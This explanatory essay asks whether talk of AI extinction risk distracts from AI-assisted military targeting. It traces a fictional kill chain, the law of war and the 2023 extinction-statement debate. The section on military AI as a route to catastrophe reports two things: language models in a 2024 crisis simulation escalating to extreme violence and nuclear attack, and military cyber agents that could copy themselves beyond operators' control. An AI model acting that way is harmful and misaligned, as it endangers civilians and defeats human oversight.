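# Does concern about AI extinction risk draw attention away from AI already used in military targeting?

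## The claim, and how AI enters a decision to strike

Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom and what to attack. Their software searches satellite images, phone records and intercepted messages for possible targets, ranks the results and presents proposed targets to an officer. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that ran Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026. A separate debate concerns extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans. Prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned of this risk.

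Some critics claim that warnings of extinction from AI take up concern, news space, money and rule-making effort. If people talked less about extinction, they argue, more of at least some of these would go to the AI already helping militaries choose targets.

The claim is that concern about extinction crowds out attention to military targeting, meaning that it causes targeting to get less attention than it otherwise would. AI-assisted strikes could kill many civilians, and newspapers could print ten articles on extinction for every one on targeting software, without the extinction articles having any effect on coverage of targeting. Targeting software might get little notice anyway, because militaries keep their systems secret and most newspaper readers live far from the strikes. Testing the claim would require a comparison with the same wars and the same software but less talk of extinction,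 which nobody can observe. Extinction warnings might even increase attention to targeting, if the people they alarm become more willing to read about AI of every kind.

The claim also doesn't depend on whether extinction risk is real. Someone can take both dangers seriously and still think that talk of extinction draws attention away from military targeting, or can think such talk is nonsense but does no harm to the victims of air strikes.

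Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made a narrower version of the claim in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Khlaaf worked on safety in the nuclear, defence and aviation fields before she joined OpenAI. She said that safety engineers ask whether a system is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose, while AI companies have borrowed their vocabulary for frameworks that assess whether a model acts autonomously or has intentions. Her complaint is easier to check than the general claim because it concerns the tests companies choose to run, and tests leave records. But it needs the same comparison. Khlaaf did not address whether the companies would have measured how often their models misidentify a target if they had never worried about autonomy.

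### Four places where attention could go missing

"Attention" covers at least four things here, and the claim could hold for one and fail for another.

Public concern is the easiest to test. A researcher can show extinction warnings to a random half of a group, show the other half something else, and then ask everyone how much they worry about harms that AI causes now. Lower concern in the first half would be direct evidence that the warnings draw attention away from those harms. Repeated opinion polls are weaker evidence, because wars and scandals also change opinion. However, the experiment measures an effect over minutes, and the critics are concerned about an effect over years.

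Extinction warnings could plausibly displace news coverage of military targeting, because an editor has a fixed number of reporters and a fixed amount of front-page space. Counting articles is not enough to test this, because a war increases reporting on targeting regardless of what else is happening. Better evidence would come from weeks when extinction warnings jump for a reason unconnected with any war, such as an open letter. If reporting on targeting then drops below its usual level, that would support the critics' claim.

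Whether concern about extinction takes money and staff away from work on military targeting depends on what particular funders and researchers would otherwise have done. It would do so if a funder moved a grant from that work to extinction research, or if a researcher switched subjects because extinction research offered paid jobs. A donor who funds extinction research but would never have paid anyone to record civilian deaths has not taken money away from that work.

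Attention can also take the form of rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to impose an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Whether states take up such demands is a fair measure of this kind of attention. Drafting records and negotiators' testimony could show that officials set aside a clause on targeting to make time for extinction risk. If they dropped it because defence ministries objected, the outcome for civilians would be the same, but concern about extinction would not have caused it.

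### One target, step by step

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. The idea is older than AI, and the steps keep changing. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* traces the American version from "Find, Fix, Fight, Finish" in the Second World War to the six steps of the 1990s: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The attraction of AI is speed. In a US exercise, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had occupied 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. ("Tactical decisions" may cover much besides permission to fire, so the figure should not be read as 3.6 seconds per strike.)

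Real targeting systems are secret, so the clearest public walkthrough of the chain is fictional. Airwars, a non-profit that investigates civilian harm from military operations, produced the interactive *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* with the AI Now Institute and released it in July 2026. It follows a single target. Airwars says that the technology in the story is real and that advanced militaries use it today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In the story, two neighbouring countries are at war, and one side's military is watching a town across the border.

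The first step is collecting data. The military has hacked the town's security cameras, holds phone registration records and has drawn a geofence, a virtual boundary, around a disused community centre. Machine-learning algorithms log every phone that crosses the boundary, dozens a day, and send an alert to an analyst's screen. Faulty sensors and mislabelled records can corrupt the data, and those errors carry into every later step. Palantir sells a real product, MetaConstellation, for this kind of work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the platform merges satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social-media posts, and that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

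Computer vision drew the military's attention to the community centre. Algorithms compare satellite images over time, using convolutional neural networks (models that learn visual patterns from examples) and autoencoders (models that learn what a normal scene looks like and flag departures from it). Over a month they flagged twelve sites, and the military designated all twelve as potential targets. At the community centre, unmarked trucks had been coming and going. But ordinary life also changes from week to week, and the software may not be able to tell a delivery from a mobilisation.

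Identification begins when a phone inside the boundary sends a text message. A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, translates it, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Registration records match the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Either the translation or the name can be wrong, because language models mistranslate dialect and a phone's registered owner is not always the person holding it. Khlaaf described a real translation error to Democracy Now!, citing an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military. A model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and people went onto a target list as a result, though someone caught the mistake.

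Next comes ranking. The military gives each resident a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, and treats seven and above as membership. Decision-tree models, which sort cases through a series of splits, calculate the score from call records, social media and camera footage. Christo gets a seven. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army; he has called members of it six times in two weeks; cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times in recent weeks. A fighter would fit all that. So would a fighter's cousin who drives past the base to work. (By press accounts, the Israeli system Lavender scored residents of Gaza in a broadly similar way.)

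Airwars warns that such models often classify civilians as combatants. Even a good model would do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a town of 50,000 people, 1,000 of them fighters, a model that catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 5% of the civilians would list 900 fighters and 2,450 civilians. Nearly three in four people on the list would be civilians, and that share rises as fighters become rarer in the population.

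An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. Unable to verify the translated posts in that time, the analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. Command sends a drone, whose object-recognition software reports a truck, then two more, with four people loading what it labels as large boxes or crates. The software classes the four as military-aged males based on their size and gait. Poor light or an unfamiliar setting can make such software fail. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

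Someone must then choose a weapon. Decision-support software can generate and rank alternative courses of action, as Wood and colleagues explain, and planners make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm from a particular attack. The forecast will be wrong if the earlier labels were wrong, because four farm workers whom the software has classed as likely fighters may not be counted as civilians. It also becomes out of date if a passer-by enters the area.

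This is also where AI is most likely to protect people. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes object recognition that alerts operators to civilians passing near a target, whom they tend to miss when focused on the target itself. It also proposes software that detects changes from the original damage estimate. Both look feasible with the same computer vision that finds targets, but a military would have to want them. A commentary in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* describes existing targeting algorithms as optimised for selecting and nominating targets rather than for reducing civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

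A commander can accept or reject the proposal without using AI, but by this stage nearly everything the commander sees has come from models used in earlier steps, and the commander may have very little time to decide. A writer in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, considers a decision loop of under 90 seconds in which AI has written the recommendation, and finds that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for the commander who acts on it. Time pressure makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence.

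During the strike, a drone may rely on recurrent neural networks, models suited to sequences, which can use a moving truck's successive positions to predict where it will be next. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the project, says that GPS jamming and radio interference can degrade these networks. AI may also help with the last step, assessment, by estimating the damage. A false estimate can hide an error made anywhere earlier in the chain, and so can poor record-keeping. After an American air strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student in Iraq, the US said in a statement published by Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that it had targeted with AI.

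### Do people control only two of the six steps?

Antipov wrote in his headline that AI already runs four of the six stages of a military strike. But in the body of his report, he explains that people took a direct part in two stages and partly oversaw a third, while the other three ran automatically. The headline figure of four includes the partly supervised stage. The Airwars project quotes the count from a recent book on American military AI, where it describes only some operations. Antipov does not name the book. It may be Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*, but this is a guess. Manson discussed *Project Maven* in a podcast with Jon Bateman, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*.

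People appear far more than twice in the fictional case. An analyst starts the surveillance, reads the translation and confirms the score, command dispatches the drone, and the analyst then interprets the video. None of them can check the software's output. Counting the steps that involve a person is therefore the wrong way to tell whether people make the decision, and the count also depends on how finely the process is divided into steps. A judge who can examine the evidence still decides the case without gathering that evidence or carrying out the sentence.

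Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues the opposite: that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, and that claims of approval in seconds without meaningful review reflect a misunderstanding. That could be true even if people carried out only two of the steps, provided those steps decided whether a strike went ahead and the people had enough time. According to Antipov, Sophia Goodfriend, a co-author of the Airwars project, doubts that a formal human presence is enough to keep human judgment central, and warns that the phrase "human in the loop" often creates a false sense of control.

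### What the law requires of the person who approves

The law of war gives some content to "enough". It places three duties on an attacker, and none of them mentions AI.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out this duty also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian where doubt remains. Christo's seven out of ten leaves doubt, but the military's cut-off makes it count as a yes. Whoever set the cut-off at seven made a legally significant decision long before the analyst started work. This is one reason Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, applies the law of war to the development of targeting AI.

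Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two. Destroying three trucks of rockets might justify a risk to bystanders that destroying three trucks of flour never could, so a mistake about the cargo distorts the estimates of both civilian harm and military advantage.

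Precautions are the practical steps: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and time that will do the least harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The missing translator matters most here, because the question is whether it was feasible to wait for one. By default, the software's three-minute limit rules out waiting, but a commander who leaves the limit in place has still decided not to wait.

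### Why "military AI" is too broad a term

Every program used before the strike in Christo's story is a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a military decision without carrying it out. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences come close to this, completing engagements on their own but within narrow limits that people set in advance.

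Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons fail in different ways. Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that decision support exposes people to automation bias, whereas autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child or recognise a surrender. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the distinction is superficial in practice, because a person who rubber-stamps proposals under pressure adds very little. She has a point about bad approvals, but the distinction is still worth keeping, because a military can repair a bad approval step with more time, better evidence or a translator on duty, and an autonomous weapon has no such step to repair. Slogans about "the loop" obscure this difference. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) treats the term as shorthand for a decision-making process in general, and cites a congressman's call for "a very strong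 human in the loop", which does not specify which decision the human makes or what they see before making it.

"Military AI" is an even vaguer term. Wood and colleagues divide the systems it covers into decision support, weapons, aids to operations such as logistics, and office administration, and argue that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. Counting newspaper stories about "military AI" would also overstate how much attention targeting gets, because the count would include stories about killer robots and supply software. Concern about killer robots might itself draw attention away from targeting. Khlaaf observed that people tend to picture military AI as a single machine of this kind, when militaries have a chain of separate algorithms. A treaty banning killer robots would not change Christo's score.

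## The 2023 extinction statement and the objection that it distracts

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

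The organisers thought extinction was the subject people found hard to raise. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks from AI and presented the statement as a way to open discussion of the most severe. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added in the announcement that the world was also grappling with immediate risks, and named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. He did not mention military targeting. The announcement referred to war only by citing nuclear weapons as a danger that countries had reduced by cooperating.

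Critics had already objected that an earlier letter distracted from present harms. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with extinction, had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement for the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse, and listed harms that the letter had left out: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrating in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege some people did not have. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute,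 told readers to focus on today's problems and to recognise science fiction presented as science.

The objection was therefore already two months old when the extinction statement appeared. That day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. In June, AI researchers wrote in The Conversation that AI that surpasses people at every task was a very speculative concept, and pointed to automated decisions in social media and the labour market. The same month, the journal *Nature* told readers in an editorial's title to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

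War hardly featured in this first round. Gebru and her co-authors mentioned migrants facing "digital border walls" but no armed force, although the US military had been running Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone footage with AI, since 2017. The *Nature* editorial did mention war, but as a future danger. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's reasoning, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, and the race makes a catastrophic conflict with new AI-powered weapons more likely. If that is right, extinction warnings help to produce more military AI, which is worse for its victims than distraction.

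### How the objection reached the war in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using Lavender, the system that scored residents of Gaza, to generate lists of people to kill. The military denied that Lavender was an AI system and called it a database. Within weeks, writers were contrasting the report with the extinction statement of May 2023. A columnist in The Irish Times quoted the statement and complained that Silicon Valley's "doomers" had nothing to say about how AI was already being used in Gaza. In *AI Is Already Being Used to Kill Palestinians in Gaza*, Bhatti called the executives and thought leaders who had warned of an existential threat "notably silent".

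Neither writer describes searching for comments by the signatories, so the silence is an impression, though perhaps a correct one. It could also have other explanations. Bhatti lists contracts that Google, Amazon and Palantir hold with the Israeli government or military, and an executive who has such a contract, or hopes for one, has reason to keep quiet about Gaza whether or not he worries about extinction. Some people behind the statement did speak about military AI. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, called in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that August for meaningful human oversight of critical AI decisions and for the world to avoid lethal autonomous weapons. They did not discuss software that proposes targets to a person.

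Later critics widened the charge. In Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an AI researcher complained that the whole field of AI ethics makes essentially no mention of war. On this account the researchers who study biased chatbots and medical diagnosis are as much at fault as those who fear a rogue superintelligence. (The extinction warnings returned in September 2026, and so did the objection.)

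### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to restate the objection as an argument that could be checked. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. It follows that the talk does distract from those harms. To test the argument, they ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone.

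Their version leaves out war. It also leaves unstated the assumption that attention is limited, which they bring up only when they evaluate it. For military targeting, the argument needs something like this:

1. People have limited concern, news space, money and rule-making effort to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Extinction warnings take up a substantial part of it.
3. Without the warnings, some of that part would have gone to AI-assisted targeting.
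4. The warnings do not also bring targeting new attention that makes up for the loss.

**Conclusion:** Extinction warnings reduce the attention that AI-assisted targeting receives.

Many critics want to go further and tell people to stop issuing the warnings. This assumes that the warnings do more harm by drawing attention away from targeting than good by reducing the risk of extinction. A person could accept the conclusion above and still reject this assumption.

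The third premise looks weakest. Targeting was not among the topics that critics in 2023 wanted to discuss instead of extinction. If they had won the argument that summer, newspapers might have printed more about deepfakes and data theft but no more about Project Maven. The critics' list had not changed much by September 2026. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives lost jobs and damaged human relationships as the imminent risks that critics of extinction talk want people to debate. The Current Affairs essay also suggests that researchers avoid the subject of targeting because the US Department of Defense funds much of their work, and because AI companies assume that American power is benevolent. If so, military money would have kept targeting off the agenda even if nobody had heard of superintelligence.

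Koçak and colleagues give some reason to think that evidence could change minds in this debate. They used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom in their values. The distraction argument is also a causal claim, so two people who care equally about a family in Gaza can disagree about it because one of them has the facts wrong.

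### Do the two concerns compete?

Price and Connelly find it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They are probably right about individuals. In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk did not lower concern about AI's immediate harms. But this doesn't show that institutions address both, because a grant-maker with a fixed budget or a negotiator with one week left may have to choose between them.

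A better reply, from Brauner and Chan, is that the dangers have common causes. Engineers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes organisations to use it before they have checked it properly. One of their examples is a system meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underrated how ill they were. Christo's score in the fictional Airwars case has the same flaw, because it measures membership of an army by phone calls and Facebook connections.

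Harms with the same causes may still need different remedies, and Brauner and Chan's four proposals would help Christo to different degrees. They want public oversight of computing power and data. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would miss a decision-tree model, which can run on an ordinary computer, though oversight of data might help if it covered phone records. They want independent auditors to inspect AI laboratories, but the software that scored Christo belongs to an army. More spending on safety and on the social effects of AI would help him only if some of it went to work on military systems. The remaining proposal, meaningful human oversight, does fit his case, because the analyst who confirmed his score had no way to check it. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

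Swoboda and colleagues find few signs that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. They report, drawing on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it had kept their funding. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. This is decent evidence that attention to present harms did not disappear, but all of it concerns civilian life, and laws on civilian AI often exempt the military. Interest might also have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

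They call the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. They give the example of a regulator choosing between measures, where removing bias from a training dataset would help with present harms but might do nothing about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, though readers can check the evidence for themselves.

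So the complements reply undermines the scarcity version of the objection where the two groups of campaigners want the same rule, as they might on human oversight, but not where they want different rules and officials have time for only one.

### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

When a company says its product might end the world, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The company can then pose as the responsible guardian of that power, and lawmakers worried about machines nobody has built may leave its current business alone. David Thorstad, a philosopher cited by Swoboda and colleagues, argues along these lines. The Current Affairs essay extends the argument to military competition, reasoning that if only the right people can be trusted with superintelligence, beating China to it starts to look like an ethical duty.

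Brauner and Chan answer that most of the signatories were academics with no job in the industry. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the statement was a sales pitch, but companies could still have benefited, since a company can profit from a professor's sincere warning. Meta's position is more awkward for the critics. Its leaders did not sign, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. One of the largest AI companies was thus making the critics' argument, which suggests that executives disagreed about which kind of talk served their interests.

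Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings brought in money. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could also explain why more people began to worry. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens lawmakers risks more regulation. Their political evidence is less convincing. Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, in part because it might burden California's AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians had not let future dangers dominate their attention. A critic could argue instead that the veto shows the companies benefited from publicity about catastrophe while avoiding regulation.

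Even if companies did gain, the critics would still have to show that attention shifted away from military targeting. They could show, for example, that legislators who set out to ask about military contracts ended up hearing about superintelligence instead. Bhatti documents the contracts and the warnings but does not connect them in this way.

Price and Connelly take up a different question, which is whether bad side effects are a reason to dismiss a warning. They compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals would fail in the cold. The worse a possible disaster, they argue, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Seven people died on Challenger, and eight billion are at stake with AI. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk they suggest the record of commercial aviation,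 about one serious accident in ten million flights. They do not claim that AI fails this test. Their complaint is that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have known that it passes. (Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote, and Price was a former academic director of it.)

This argument is persuasive against the demand that people stop warning of extinction, since a true warning stays true even if a company profits from it. But it doesn't address the side effects of those warnings, and it may even make things worse for the victims of targeting errors. If attention is scarce, comparing eight billion possible deaths with the deaths in one war will favour the eight billion almost every time, even at very low odds. Price and Connelly avoid this result only because they deny that the two concerns compete. They also say that institutions should listen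 to people with relevant training, above all when the message is unwelcome. That rule applies equally to Khlaaf, a safety engineer with an unwelcome message about targeting software.

### Who gives the orders?

Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the kind of attention AI gets. They wrote that language about powerful digital minds "misattributes agency" because it leads people to hold the machine responsible rather than its builders. In war, the officers who set the cut-off score and approve the strike are also responsible. The 2023 statement names no human actor and describes the risk as coming "from AI".

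The writers on Gaza pressed this point harder than the argument about scarcity. The subtitle of Jacobin's *Israel’s War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI* describes AI as a tool for atrocities that are "100% man-made". The Irish Times columnist pointed out that the most horrifying part of +972's account was the rule for how many civilians a strike could kill, which officers had set without any help from an algorithm.

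Some scholarship supports the worry about language. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review research on why people treat AI as human. A sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the grammatical role of a speaker, so readers may credit it with intentions. They cautiously suggest that grammar may strengthen the habit of treating AI as human without being its real cause.

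More coverage of targeting would not fix the problem, because a newspaper could double its reporting from Gaza and still write in every article that the AI chose the house. Even Bhatti, who wants executives held accountable, writes that AI "can kill on a scale and at a speed" beyond human capacity. This framing evidently arises without extinction warnings, although they may reinforce it.

Defenders of the warnings can reply that many of them involve people. Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to extinction. In one, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival. In the other, accidents or malicious users cause the disaster, such as by using AI to design a pathogen. The complaint about agency applies mainly to the first route. But according to the Current Affairs essay, the "bad actors" in the misuse scenarios are never the US Department of Defense, which spends more on AI weapons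 than anyone else. Readers of these scenarios therefore learn to fear terrorists with chatbots without hearing about military officers on their own side who use AI-generated target lists.

### What the focus on weapons of mass destruction left out

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make the most specific version of the objection in *Mind the Gap*, though they address a narrower concern than extinction. They argue that policymakers focused on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and that this focus "occluded" discussion of intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, for which armed forces already use AI.

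They trace the effect through one regulation. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, made companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. Such thresholds were based on the idea that more computation might give a model dangerous new abilities, such as helping to design a weapon. Almost no model passed the general threshold in 2024. A military can train a smaller commercial model further on its own data, and the order would not have required anyone to report it, because the thresholds were based on computation regardless of how the buyer used the model.

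Khlaaf and colleagues would have regulated data instead. Commercial models learn from huge collections of text and images that include personal information, which is also useful for deciding whom to watch or attack. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and militaries to trace where a model's data and human labelling came from. They also suggest militaries may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models altogether.

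The reply that concerns help each other is weak here. Deleting virology papers from a training set does not remove the phone numbers, or vice versa. Brauner and Chan's proposal to monitor large amounts of computing power closely resembles the measure that Khlaaf and colleagues criticise. The warning about biological weapons may well be true, but the order still did not address military targeting.

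*Mind the Gap* leaves open whether officials failed to think of targeting or left it out to weaken regulation. If they meant to weaken regulation, fear of biological weapons gave them a convenient subject, but they might have found another. The examples from Gaza also fit the argument awkwardly. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Lavender and the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, are not foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the order was about. Even a perfect rule for foundation models would not have covered either system.

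Their forecast has held up better. In 2024 they could point only to proposals and sales pitches for using commercial models to find targets, such as Microsoft's suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help train Pentagon systems to see a battlefield. They can now point to a real case, the use of Claude in the war with Iran.

### Military AI as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between focusing on extinction and focusing on war because they think military AI could cause the catastrophe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) agree with critics that a focus on superintelligence may not deal adequately with the immediate problems of military AI. But they consider those problems large, and cite a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models played the leaders of countries in a simulated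 crisis. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of extreme violence or nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control experts on ways to verify agreements, as scientists once did for nuclear missiles.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe another route. They liken an armed robot that escapes its operators to an industrial accident, because it runs out of fuel and ammunition. A military program that plans and carries out cyberattacks has no such limit, because it can copy itself. They expect governments to build such programs to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, and to deploy them before testing them properly.

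This is a real answer to the scarcity version, since a foundation that pays only for work on catastrophic risk would have a reason to fund work on military AI. But it gives the foundation much less reason to fund work on AI-assisted targeting. Software could misidentify thousands of civilians without making human extinction any more likely, and could help to start a nuclear war even if it made no such errors. A funder who cared about military AI only because it could lead to catastrophe would begin with nuclear command and cyberattacks, and might never fund work on the problem of an analyst having three minutes to check a name.

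Dubber and Lazar also reverse the distraction argument. They accuse safety researchers of describing loss of control too vaguely and overlooking its most plausible military form. They accuse scholars of military ethics of fixating on killer robots and who is to blame when one kills, while neglecting the possibility that an armed force loses control of its AI. They base these criticisms on selected books and papers, not a count across the field, and don't claim that either group's work caused the other's neglect.

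If both complaints are fair, they suggest that researchers neglect military targeting because they write about what they know, rather than because extinction risk crowds it out. A specialist in superintelligence who gave up the subject would still not know the law of war or have access to a classified targeting system, and might well take up some other civilian question. AI-assisted targeting fits neither specialism as Dubber and Lazar describe them, because the software remains under its operators' control and a person still approves the strike.

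## The Zurich experiments and other measures of attention

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI's future lower concern about the harms it causes now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

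Each experiment compared four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Another read about harms that AI already causes, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that people would react to the content rather than the writing.

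Participants then rated problems that AI might cause on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how much it would matter if it did. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

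The existential headlines did alarm people. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
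| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many, a few will look convincing by luck, so the adjusted P value corrects for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

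Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that clearly remains significant after the correction. The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This is the largest effect in the table, and it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was bigger and had each person rate every harm on the list instead of one picked at random. A simple average of the two impact results is still a fall of about 0.15 points. A calculation from the third experiment's published P values alone suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. So if these headlines reduce concern about immediate harms at all, they reduce it very little.

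The paper's title is firmer than that. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the result "rather definitive". It says the paper's chart shows that existential headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harms, but the adjusted values do not show a clear increase.

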